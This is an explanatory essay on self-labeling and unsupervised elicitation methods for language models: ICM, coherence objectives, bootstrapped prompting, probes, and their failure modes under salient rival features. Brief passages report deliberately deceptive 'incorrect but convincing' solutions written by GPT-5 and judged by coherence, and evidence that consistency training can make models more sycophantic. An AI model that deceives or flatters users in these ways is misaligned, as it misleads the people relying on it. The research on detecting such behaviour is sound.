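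The sauce example shows how coherence differs from mutual predictability. Mayonnaise on both foods has a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, and mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries has a coherence of log₂ 0.175, or −2.51. Under mutual predictability, the mayonnaise pair scores a perfect 0 because everyone who puts mayonnaise on one food puts it on the other. It would still score 0 if only one person in a thousand ate that way. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about circular support in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree.

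Negated coherence is also a description length in bits. The most efficient code for a message with probability *p* uses −log₂ *p* bits, rounded up. Before rounding, the mayonnaise pair takes 1.74 bits and each alternative takes 2.51. The most coherent set of labels has the shortest description for someone who has the same model.

For True and False labels, a model that can only guess needs 1 bit per label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 claims. A model that gives each correct label a probability of 0.95 needs only 74 bits for the correct set. A correct label with a probability of 0.05 takes 4.3 bits.

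### What checked labels add

Short descriptions are useful because few labelings have one. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings of 1,000 claims, at most 2⁷⁴ can be described in 74 bits or less, since each of these has a probability of at least 2⁻⁷⁴ and the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose a developer checks 520 randomly drawn claims and keeps the shortest labeling that agrees with every check. A given labeling with errors on more than 10 percent of the claims would pass all the checks with a probability below 0.9⁵²⁰. Even with 2⁷⁴ candidates, the chance that any such labeling passes is at most about 3 percent, so the labeling the developer keeps is very likely to be at least 90 percent accurate.

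*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proves a similar guarantee for a more forgiving rule, which allows some disagreement with the checked labels. The rule picks the labeling with the highest value of

accuracy on the checked labels − √((2 × description length + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where N is the number of checked labels and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If the correct labels take L bits to describe, the accuracy of the chosen labeling is at least

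1 − √((4L + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

The guarantee is good when the correct labels take few bits to describe under the pretrained model and the developer has many checked labels, but it is much weaker than the simple counting argument. With L at 74 bits and δ at 5 percent, 1,000 checks guarantee only 45 percent accuracy, which is worse than guessing. Guaranteeing 90 percent would take about 30,800 checks for a set of 1,000 claims.

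ICM has no checked labels, so neither argument applies to it. Every labeling with a short description remains a candidate, and ICM picks the one with the shortest description it can find.

### Which model should measure the descriptions?

A description length depends on the model that assigns the probabilities, which the paper calls the prior. Its main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns the choice of prior for the penalized rule above. For any distribution Q over labelings, with probability at least 1 − δ,

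accuracy ≥ average accuracy under Q − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / N) − √((2 + o(1)) / (N log₂(1/δ))) × B

Here B is the average number of bits the prior needs to describe a labeling drawn from Q, and o(1) vanishes as δ shrinks. The published statement has a sign error in one part of B. The form above comes from the proof, and the error doesn't change which prior is best. If Q is the distribution that generates the correct labels, the bound is highest when the prior is as close as possible to Q in KL divergence.

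The theorem assumes that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than B, so it applies only when the failure probability δ is extremely small. If B is 74 bits and "much larger" means ten times, δ is 2⁻⁷⁴⁰. The first penalty alone then stays above 10 percentage points until N reaches about 148,000.

The abstract of the January 2026 version of *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* called this kind of regularization optimal. The later version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, claims only that it optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The researchers warn that this is weaker than being the best method in practice. Any valid lower bound can be loosened by subtracting something from it, and a method can then be found that is optimal for the looser bound. A method can also be the best in the worst case but do worse than others on typical problems. The researchers did not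 compare coherence with other regularizers.

They recommend a pretrained language model as the prior because it has seen the largest sample of the data-generating distribution. This step is questionable because that distribution produces correct labels in the theorem, while pretraining text contains whatever people wrote. A prior close to the distribution of human text is therefore close to the distribution of correct labels only on subjects where people mostly write what is true.

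### The unproved step

To explain why coherence might work without checked labels, the paper argues that pretraining has already supplied them. It starts from an identity that holds for any exact Bayesian:

log P(new labels | pretraining data) + log P(pretraining data) = log P(new labels) + log P(pretraining data | new labels)

Because the pretraining data are fixed, searching for the most coherent new labels under a pretrained model also means searching for labels that are simple in themselves and make the pretraining data easy to predict. The second property resembles accuracy on checked labels.

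Conjecture 5.9 goes further by proposing that maximizing coherence alone is asymptotically equivalent to the penalized rule if the number of unlabeled inputs is chosen correctly. That number should grow with the number of relevant pretraining examples. The supporting argument assumes that training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that per-input averages converge as the sets grow. The researchers prove neither assumption and say that nothing else in the paper depends on the conjecture.

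If it holds, too many unlabeled inputs would outweigh what the model learned in pretraining, just as large sets outweigh the prior in the toy model of truth and popular belief. Popular belief overtook truth after only about 85 labels in the toy example, but the researchers expect the ideal number of inputs to be much larger than the sets that ICM uses. No experiment has measured the limit for a real task.

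### Searching by Gibbs sampling

The paper finds coherent labels using Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing from a complicated joint distribution. The procedure hides the label of one randomly chosen input, draws a new label from the model's prediction given all the other labels, and repeats. Raising the predicted probabilities to a power β before each draw makes likely labels more likely.

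Each draw uses the same prediction as mutual predictability. In the long run, the procedure samples labelings in proportion to their joint probability raised to the power β, because when two labelings differ in one label, the ratio of their joint probabilities equals the ratio of the model's predictions for that label. When β is very large, a draw almost always gives an input its most probable label, as ICM does before applying its own acceptance rule.

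The sampler must be able to reach every labeling, which it can't do in the sauce example. Starting from mustard and ketchup, it can never move to mayonnaise on both, because it changes one sauce at a time and would have to pass through a pair with zero probability. If such pairs are very unlikely but not impossible, the sampler gets there eventually, but it may take a long time, especially when β is large. The proof of convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a search of practical length will find the most coherent labels.

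### Math answers

The researchers tested a faster variant on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. They did 100 runs, each with 100 questions and 40 rounds. In every round, the model kept a random share of its answers as examples and resampled the rest. A rerun added 200 questions that never appeared among the examples.

| Share of answers kept each round | Training questions, first experiment | Training questions, rerun | New questions, rerun |
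|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 24.9% → 35.6% | 23.3% → 44.9% | 30.5% → 38.1% |
| 45% | 24.9% → 33.6% | 23.3% → 45.1% | 30.8% → 40.2% |
| 65% | 24.9% → 31.9% | 23.3% → 42.5% | 30.4% → 39.7% |
| 85% | 24.9% → 27.7% | 23.3% → 40.4% | 30.5% → 40.0% |

Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points on new questions, so the improvement was not limited to the training questions. However, the two experiments differ by more than 9 points in final training accuracy, with standard errors of about 1 point or less. The paper describes the setups as the same and does not explain the gap. It also cites a published GSM8K score of 44.4 percent for this model, obtained with different prompting. The procedure may therefore have recovered an ability that the model already had.

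In the first experiment, the runs that kept 25 percent of the answers also reached a peak accuracy of 45.9 percent, which is the average of each run's best round. Finding those rounds requires the correct answers, and picking the best of many noisy rounds inflates the result. In the rerun, the same calculation for that setting gave 56.2 percent, while the average accuracy across those runs never exceeded 45.7 percent in any round.

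### Coherence as a lie detector

Another experiment used coherence to judge answers instead of choosing them. GPT-5 wrote both honest and deliberately "incorrect but convincing" solutions to groups of about five related problems in advanced mathematics. When the judge, a Qwen3 model with only 0.6 billion parameters, scored each solution separately by its log probability, the deceptive solutions scored higher. But the honest solutions scored higher on coherence, measured as how much more probable a group of solutions became when the judge read them together.

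They suggest that a false argument has to leave out statements that would expose it, so it fits poorly with other material on the topic. But the successful measure is coherence minus the separate log probabilities. Coherence is the sum of that measure and the log probabilities, which favor opposite sides here, so the experiment doesn't show that a search for maximum coherence would pick the honest solutions. The researchers also note that lies written on request may differ from those that arise naturally or through adversarial training.

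A comparison of priors has a similar weakness. The researchers measured the coherence of eight chatbots' answers to open-ended research questions under Qwen3 models of various sizes, then compared it with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. As the Qwen3 models grew, the match between coherence and ratings improved most for base models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. This is some support for using a base model, but eight chatbots are a small sample, and votes measure which answers people prefer, and those may not be correct.

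### Too much coherence

After many rounds of Gibbs sampling, the researchers sometimes found that answers read unnaturally to humans while still scoring well on automated benchmarks. In a separate test, they ran 2,048 rounds on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. The model's answer about photosynthesis eventually included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers call this setup "lightly cherry-picked", and two other setups gave less consistent results. Still, the result shows that answers can become more alike in ways unrelated to accuracy.

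The paper distinguishes two causes of over-optimization. The first is that the prior may differ slightly from what developers want, which should have little effect on accuracy but could seriously damage a property such as readability. The second is that the unlabeled inputs may be concentrated in a narrow subject that pretraining barely covered, and accuracy can then suffer without limit. The paper proposes stopping early, using fewer inputs or lowering β. However, to know when to stop, developers must measure the property they care about, and self-labeling is meant for cases where they often cannot.

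*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends consistency as a general training objective but warns against using it alone, because a model could satisfy it by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. The paper proposes either combining consistency with training that rewards helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far the model can move from its pretrained behavior. It also cites evidence that consistency training can make models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user.

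### Can a coherent falsehood win?

Coherent labels can still be false, just as a conspiracy theory can be coherent. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* argues that pretraining makes this less likely. The model has absorbed a great deal of factual text, so most false systems of belief contradict that text and score poorly. Stronger reasoning should also expose less obvious contradictions. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, likewise start from the premise that self-improvement cannot create information that the model lacks. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* acknowledges that it is still an open question whether pretraining is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

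They do offer a condition for success: the correct labels must have a shorter description than an average labeling drawn from the model. The running example shows that this is not enough. Suppose again that the prior favors truth by 100 to 1, and that the model is 90 percent confident about what is true and 95 percent confident about what most people believe. For 1,000 claims, the description lengths are:

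- Average labeling drawn from the model: about 467 bits
- Correct labels: 152 bits
- Labels that follow popular belief: 81 bits

The correct labels easily meet the condition, and popular belief still wins.

Checking some labels would help, but slowly. If the two tasks disagree on 5 percent of the claims, about 60 random checks have a 95 percent chance of including at least one claim that popular belief gets wrong. But a rule that picks the labeling with the shortest description can keep popular belief and treat that claim as an exception, which adds 4.2 bits to the description. The correct labels have the shorter description only after 17 exceptions, or about 340 random checks.

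The reply about pretraining works best for falsehoods that are rare or inconsistent in the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on math problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error generator could produce. When each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one, a model that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability.

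With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59 percent. When one false rule produced all the errors, models with 86 million to 3 billion parameters scored only 49 to 51 percent. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the model preferred the false solution in 90 percent of pairs. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, where the correct solution was preferred 56 percent of the time.

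Krestnikov earlier argued that models prefer whichever system of answers has the shorter description, but withdrew this claim after better measurements. The models did not favor the correct answers more when the false rule had to store more constants. Krestnikov tested small models trained on artificial data and makes no claims about commercial ones, but the results cast doubt on the idea that pretraining always favors truth over a coherent alternative. Popular misconceptions are common in text and fairly systematic. In existing models, Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods often followed a prominent feature instead of the intended one.

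Even when a model answers one question several times, agreement among its answers does not prove them correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) examined majority voting over nine attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Each of two models gave the correct answer at least once but a particular wrong answer more often on 6.6 percent of the problems.

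### A guarantee that needs no labels

A different definition of coherence does give a guarantee without checked labels. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces the original model with the closest coherent one. They prove that the new model is no further from the ideal model than the original, provided the ideal model is coherent and belongs to the set of models under consideration. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem for a family of divergences that includes KL divergence. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the result to final answers, so the text leading up to them can vary.

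The improvement may not correct a wrong label. Suppose a model sees two equally common wordings of the electron claim and gives True a probability of 0.30 for one and 0.10 for the other. The closest coherent model in KL divergence gives True a probability of 0.18 for both. The average log loss on the correct answer, True, falls from 1.75 to 1.72 nats, but the coherent model still answers False.

The loss would have fallen by the same amount if False had been the correct answer, because the improvement comes from removing a disagreement between the two wordings, which is a defect whichever answer is correct. Popular belief also stays the same when someone rephrases the question, so the theorem equally guarantees that the new model is no further from popular belief than the old one.

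## Which task wins when several fit the data?

When several tasks fit the same labels, a Bayesian model favors the one with the highest prior. When the model also writes the labels, tasks that it can apply confidently have an additional advantage. The prior depends not only on pretraining but also on the wording of the prompt, the names of the labels and the inputs. In experiments since 2023, models have often followed an unintended feature, sometimes even when the prompt named the right one.

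### What goes into the prior

Tong and colleagues write out the posterior for a complete prompt. Slightly rearranged, it is

weight of a task ∝ pretraining prior × P(instruction | task) × P(inputs | task) × P(labels | inputs, task)

The first three factors don't depend on the labels, so together they act as the prior for a self-labeling search.

The pretraining prior reflects how often text that follows each task appeared in the pretraining data. Azizian and Hasan's theorem implies that rarer tasks can take more examples to identify.

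Models can also favor the simpler task. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, trained Transformers on nested families of tasks, in which the complex family could reproduce any pattern from the simple one. When the examples came from the simple family, the models favored it, although both families fit. A case study with GPT-4 on logical functions showed the same tendency. Bayes' rule explains this without any built-in preference for simplicity, because a flexible family spreads its probability over many possible patterns and so gives each one less. This should count against a contrived rule such as "true, except for claims about lasers". It helps less against popular belief, which is not obviously more complex than truth.

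An instruction shifts the odds between tasks once. Suppose "Decide whether each claim is true" is 20 times as likely to introduce labels based on truth as labels based on popular belief. Including it then adds ln 20, or 3.0 nats, to the log odds of truth. This equals the evidence from about 34 genuine labels at the rate of 0.088 nats per label in the earlier worked example. In the example where popular belief overtook truth after about 85 self-written labels, the instruction would delay this to about 140.

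In Tong and colleagues' formula, repeating an instruction word for word adds no evidence, but each independently worded paraphrase does. A developer could therefore try placing a differently worded description of the intended task beside every input, so that the evidence for that task grows with the number of inputs. This is an extrapolation from the formula, and real models may treat the paraphrases as near-copies.

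Label names matter even when their meanings are close. Krishna Kumar cites several earlier papers in which replacing "positive" with "great" could change accuracy by tens of points.

The wording of the inputs can also change the apparent task. Alizadeh and colleagues tested whether models affirm 38 human rights for each of 213 social groups. Some statements said that a group has a right, and others said that it should have the right. Models made far fewer errors with "should". The researchers attribute this to human aspirations that the models have learned, but "should" also rules out reading the statement as a claim about whether a group, such as poor people, has the right in practice.

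On this benchmark, ICM lowered the average error rate to 4.1 percent, from 12.0 percent for base models without examples. The result is hard to interpret because the correct answer is always to affirm the right in question, so a search that drifted toward labeling everything True would also make fewer errors.

### When examples fit two features

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave models examples that fit two features equally well. In one prompt, the reviews labeled 1 were all positive movie reviews and those labeled 0 were all negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or subject. It then tested the models on inputs where the two features implied different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

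Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label, and each test had 1,200 inputs. The models were two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. Both had a strong bias toward sentiment over features such as length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". Neither had a clear bias when the choice was between whether a comment was toxic and, for example, which religion it mentioned.

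The two models differed on pairs of sentences. When the label could indicate either whether one sentence followed from the other or whether the text came from a government document or fiction, davinci labeled by source 88 percent of the time. Text-davinci-002 did so only 29 percent of the time, possibly because instruction tuning had exposed it to similar tasks. ICM uses base models, so davinci's behavior is more relevant, although davinci is an old model.

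Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward the less standard feature. The table shows how often the models followed it, averaged over datasets.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
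| Eight of the 16 examples fit only that feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Meaningful label words helped the base model considerably, but instructions did not. This suggests that for a self-labeling method, label words may matter more than the task description. But label words worked mainly for features related to meaning. With suitable words, text-davinci-002 followed the source of the text 95.5 percent of the time, up from 28.7 percent. The same change slightly reduced its use of lexical overlap (whether all the words of one sentence also appear in the other).

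The last row is hard to reconcile with a simple Bayesian calculation. If 10 percent of labels are wrong, eight labels that fit only one feature multiply its odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million, yet text-davinci-002 still followed the other feature almost half the time. Either its prior was extremely lopsided, it made poor use of the labels, or it could not detect some of the features reliably. Si and colleagues reached no conclusion about how these preferences arise in pretraining.

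Later work has found the same dependence on ambiguous examples. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) gave a model examples such as [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, which fit both "choose the first number" and "choose the even number". The model's accuracy at choosing the even number was 0 percent with these examples and 94 percent with examples that fit only the even-number rule, such as [3, 4] → 4. The ambiguous examples also weakened the internal signals for the even-number task and activated those for the first-number task. Nothing in the ambiguous examples favored the even number, so the score of zero doesn't really show a failure to learn.

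Models can also pick up shallow features. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, showed that a model's predictions depend on input length if length and label are related in the examples. They also used suitable examples to counteract a length bias acquired in fine-tuning. In a self-labeling search, the model could accidentally create such a relationship in its early labels and then use it as evidence for later ones.

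### How many examples is a task description worth?

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures the value of a task description by how many examples it replaces. If four examples and a description lead to the same prediction error as 14 examples alone, the description is worth ten examples. The paper treats a description as a prior with two properties. Its specificity is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task when it applies, and its reliability is the probability that it applies. An unreliable description might be out of date or belong to a different task.

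They work out the values for linear regression, where the task is a list of *d* coefficients and the description supplies a guess for each one. Its specificity *c* is the inverse of the variance around the guess, on a scale where one example adds about 1. If the description always applies and the model knows little else, it is worth about

c + d + 1 examples

before the model has seen any. With five coefficients and *c* at 100, that is 106 examples.

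A small chance that the description is irrelevant removes most of this value. At 90 percent reliability, the same description is worth 4.7 examples. Making it more specific hardly helps, because raising *c* from 1 to 100 only increases the value from 4.1 to 4.7. Without examples, there is no evidence of whether the description applies, so the best predictor has to allow for both possibilities. When the model starts with very little information, the limit is p²d, where *p* is the reliability.

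Genuine examples remove much of the limit because they show whether the description applies. After 100 examples, the unreliable description is worth another 83.5 examples. Self-written labels cannot show this, because if the model labels claims using a misleading description, its labels will agree with that description and appear to confirm it.

Most real descriptions are also incomplete. "More helpful and harmless", for example, doesn't specify how much helpfulness to give up for safety. In the regression model, a reliable description of three of the five coefficients is at first worth only 3.2 examples, however precise it is. After 100 examples, which fill in the other two coefficients, the description is worth 44 examples.

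Nguyen and colleagues then tested language models on a simpler problem, estimating an unknown average from a few noisy numbers. The description stated a range for the average that was as informative as 36 examples. An ideal Bayesian given the same prompt gained as much from the description as from 34.6 examples. When the models answered without reasoning first, none of the five tested gained even a third as much. With reasoning, four of six models had errors close to the Bayesian's.

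The researchers also told three models that the description had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. That chance of error reduced the description's value for a Bayesian learner to 5.0 examples. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched this value with reasoning, but without it the description was worth only about 1 example to them.

ICM takes each label directly from the model's next-token probabilities, without any reasoning first, so it may also make poor use of the task description. The comparison is loose, because recognizing what "true" means doesn't require the arithmetic needed to combine numbers by their precision, which many models cannot do in one step.

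### A preference that nobody could infer

The poem experiment by Wen and colleagues removes the useful part of the description. In this experiment, ICM failed to find a preference for poems that mention the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, the researchers kept only pairs in which one poem mentioned the sun and the other didn't, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged them.

Wen and colleagues conclude that their method cannot elicit a concept unless it is salient to the model. The theory suggests a more specific explanation, that the search may miss the concept's labels even if they score well. A mention of the sun is easy to detect, so labels based on it should be highly predictable from one another. In a large set, they might score higher than labels based on the model's idea of a good poem. But ICM starts with random labels and an instruction about quality, and neither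 directs the search toward the sun labels. Comparing the score of the sun labels with that of the labels ICM found would show whether the objective or the search caused the failure.

Even a perfect search could not distinguish a preference for the sun from the opposite preference, so a person has to supply some information about the preference.

### Stress tests with a more salient rival

In the poem experiment, the prompt left out the intended task. Canavan and colleagues studied the more worrying case in which the prompt names the task but the data contain a more salient feature. They also tested one-sided training sets and questions with no factual answer. Most experiments used the base Llama 3.1 8B model, and none let the model reason before answering.

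| Method | How it scores a claim | Correct labels it trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting without examples | Compares the probabilities of the two labels | None |
| Prompting with random labels | The same, after randomly labeled examples | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The same, after examples that the model labeled in the previous round | None |
| CCS probe | Finds a direction in the activations that gives a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores | None |
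| PCA probe | Finds the direction along which the activations for the two labels differ most variably | None |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Learns a direction from simple comparisons of numbers | Easy task only |
| Combined probe | Trains on the CCS objective and the easy labels together | Easy task only |
| Ensembles | Add up the scores of many random or PCA probes | None, or easy task only |

For comparison, the researchers also trained probes and filled prompts with correct labels from the task itself.

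In the first tests, the model had to judge which of two solutions to a school math problem was more correct, when one was correct and the other incorrect. In one version, the prompt added "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. When one solution instead had unusual punctuation added, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy. Rewriting one solution in the past or future tense changed most results by less than 2 points.

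The professor's remark is an ambiguous test of salience, because in ordinary text a professor's answer is good evidence about the truth. Suppose the model gives one solution odds of 3 to 1, but a professor who is right 90 percent of the time favors the other. A Bayesian labeling by truth should then prefer the professor's answer by 3 to 1. In the experiment the professor was right only half the time, but a model could discover this only by checking the answers on problems that were easy for it. The lower accuracy may therefore come as much from misplaced trust in the professor as from a switch to labeling by agreement.

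Political statements give a cleaner result. Canavan and colleagues used LIAR, a dataset of comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions agreed more with leaning than with correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, the predictions still agreed more with leaning for every method except the ensembles of PCA probes.

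The toy model predicts this result for bootstrapped prompting. A statement's wording often reveals its political leaning, while its accuracy may depend on a figure or date that an 8-billion-parameter model hasn't learned. The model can therefore predict leaning more confidently than accuracy, and that advantage applies to every label. The easy-to-hard probe also failed, even though it was trained on correct labels for number comparisons.

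Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, but bootstrapped prompting's did not. This suggests that the more salient task does not always win, and that prompting methods may respond to the wording of the question in cases where probes do not.

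### One-sided training sets

In the math data, the CCS and PCA probes did at least as well when every training solution was incorrect as when half were correct, but much worse when every solution was correct. The first result is surprising because the method subtracts the average activation for each label word before training. When every solution is incorrect, this step should also remove much of the difference between true and false.

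Every unsupervised method did poorly on the command sequences when nearly all the training examples were safe. The easy-to-hard probe has an advantage here because it never trains on the command sequences. It had an 87 percent chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and a 67 percent chance with the 8-billion-parameter model.

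*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog version of the study, attributes part of the difficulty to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would learn almost nothing about safety. This also explains why results were already poor when the training set was balanced.

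### Questions with no factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer. In a test with the 70-billion-parameter model, Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score the math solutions very high or very low and the opinions in between.

The measure of relative confidence was the variation among math scores as a share of the total variation in an equal mixture of math and opinion scores. This share would approach 100 percent if every opinion received the same middling score, and it would be 50 percent if opinion scores were spread out like math scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60 percent, including some that ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 percent of the time.

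The low scores had different causes. CCS mostly learned to tell math from politics. Bootstrapped prompting treated the opinions as factual claims and ended up labeling all the politically liberal answers correct. The model adopted a coherent political position, although the question called for none. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture of math and politics is artificial. The contrast between subjects may have made the CCS failure more likely.

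### How far the results carry over to ICM

Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because it takes less compute and Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy. Similar accuracy on ordinary benchmarks doesn't guarantee the same behavior when a salient rival task is present. However, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* relates both methods to the same coherence objective, and both fill the prompt with the model's own labels when predicting new ones.

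Unlike bootstrapping, ICM scores whole sets of labels and repairs contradictions. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses the main weakness of CCS, which is that many prominent features satisfy logical consistency. But when the data are political statements, labels for political leaning are also highly predictable from one another. If the model predicts leaning more confidently than accuracy, the wrong labels will score higher on mutual predictability.

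Repairing contradictions would not help much either. A rule against labeling two opposing claims both True still permits labels that follow a party line or always match the professor's view. The failures on LIAR and on the professor's remarks therefore probably extend to ICM, at least with models of this size. The conclusion is weaker for one-sided data, where the result depends on which constraints ICM uses, and for news comments, where bootstrapping did better than the other methods. The probe results are the least relevant, because probes do not use labels in a prompt.

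The results may also not hold for larger models. The salience tests used only the 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might have learned enough about politics to be as confident about facts as about political leaning.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, hoping that some would track the truth even if the most salient one didn't. In the version without any correct labels, the method adds 128 or 256 probes one at a time. It keeps a new probe's scores if the probe agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, and reverses them otherwise. This prevents the probes from canceling out, but it also allows a feature shared by many probes to dominate the total, whether or not that feature is truth.

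The other remedy was to add an easy task with correct labels. The combined probe trains on the easy labels and the unlabeled hard data together. An ensemble can also use the easy labels to weight its probes, and a probe's weight grows exponentially with how well it ranks the easy examples. A probe that ranks a true comparison above a false one 90 percent of the time gets about 20 times the weight of one that does so 60 percent of the time.

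PCA ensembles avoided the political feature in LIAR but not the toxicity feature in the news comments. Other variants improved some results without solving any of the three problems reliably. Normalizing activations separately for each cluster of examples, a remedy other researchers had proposed for salient features, made little difference on the math problems with a professor. Adding more easy datasets to the number comparisons did not improve the easy-to-hard probe much in preliminary tests.

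Easy labels can only rule out features that give wrong answers on the easy task. Political leaning doesn't help decide which of two numbers is larger, so a probe that tracks only leaning should get little weight. But nearly everyone can compare two numbers correctly, so these labels provide no evidence against a probe that tracks popular belief. To separate popular belief from truth, the easy set would need claims that people often get wrong but that the developers can label with confidence.

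For one-sided data, Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a rough classifier, such as the model given no examples, and then resampling the data to balance the guessed labels. They note that this could fail if the classifier itself follows a salient feature or gives confident answers to impossible questions.

### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues discovered these failures by comparing predictions with correct labels. They also used correct labels to set the direction of the CCS and PCA probes and to choose which model layer the probes read. Developers would not have these labels if, for example, they wanted to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

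It is hard to tell from the outputs when labels follow an unintended feature. Labels that follow political leaning, for example, are consistent with one another and the model predicts them confidently, so their high coherence score would look like success. Good results on standard math or preference benchmarks would not rule this out either, because those datasets may contain no feature more salient than the intended one.

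Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets built to contain the problems expected in real use. To test for a salient rival task, such a dataset needs examples on which the rival and the intended task disagree, with labels people can trust. The test can reveal only the rivals its designers thought of. For example, a developer who suspects that a method is following political leaning can check for that, but might miss another feature the method is following.

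## Do coherent labels explain the gains?

ICM's benchmark gains could have come from coherent labels or merely from having examples in the prompt. Without examples, the base models scored near chance on two of the three tasks, so almost anything that clarified the task might have helped.

The first explanation is that the search finds labels that fit a single task, and the model infers the task from them. Random labels should then help little, and accuracy should keep rising with more good labels in the prompt. The second explanation is that the model can already do the task, and any examples in the right format are enough to prompt it to do so. Random labels should then do almost as well as golden ones, a few examples should provide most of the benefit, and searching for coherent labels should add little.

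### Random labels

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by running parts of ICM individually, with the same datasets and base models. The simplest part was a prompt with a few randomly labeled examples, half True and half False.

On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within a point of that achieved with golden labels. A single random label carries no information about which responses are better, so the gain must have come from seeing the format or the kind of question. On the math task, the model scored about 51 percent without examples. It reached only about 61 percent with random labels, using four examples, and about 68 percent with golden labels, using 16. Random labels therefore accounted for roughly 10 of the 17 points gained with golden labels, and the other seven depended on pairing labels with the right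 solutions.

The results on blog posts contradict the reminder explanation more directly, because randomly labeled examples made the model significantly less accurate than no examples at all. This fits the Bayesian account, since random labels are evidence that the label is unrelated to the author's gender. If the model already understands the question, such examples can only mislead it.

Shrivastava and colleagues measure each method's gain over a prompt without examples as a share of the gain from many golden labels. On the three main tasks, two randomly labeled examples produced 53 to 93 percent of the gain from golden labels. They also fine-tuned models on predictions made with random examples in the prompt. This closed 62 to 96 percent of the gap between an untrained model and one fine-tuned on golden labels.

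### Consistency and bootstrapping

Logical consistency helped even without any examples. Suppose the model gives "A is better than B" a 0.70 probability of being True and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.60. Labeling each claim separately makes both True, so one label must be wrong. The consistency rule labels only the more probable claim True. Without the rule, a model that leans toward True can score near chance even if it usually gives the higher probability to the claim that favors the better response.

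Fine-tuning on labels corrected in this way nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels for Alpaca and the math task, but not for TruthfulQA. Neither explanation fully accounts for this, since the labeling prompts contained no examples. However, the researchers labeled 512 inputs at a time and fine-tuned the model after each batch, so earlier batches may have acted like examples in a prompt.

Bootstrapping begins with the model's guesses from a prompt without examples. Shrivastava and colleagues put eight of these guesses in each new prompt to label more inputs, then used 128 of the resulting labels as examples for the test questions. On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of golden labels. The math task needed at least two rounds to improve much, and Alpaca had little room to improve. On the blog posts, one round matched golden labels, although random labels had lowered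 accuracy.

Bootstrapping with consistency enforced after each round closed 83 to 100 percent of the prompting gap and 91 to 99 percent of the fine-tuning gap. More rounds or longer prompts added 2 points at most. Choosing only the most confident predictions as examples improved results on TruthfulQA after one round but made little difference after several, so ICM's success probably doesn't depend on labeling easy questions first.

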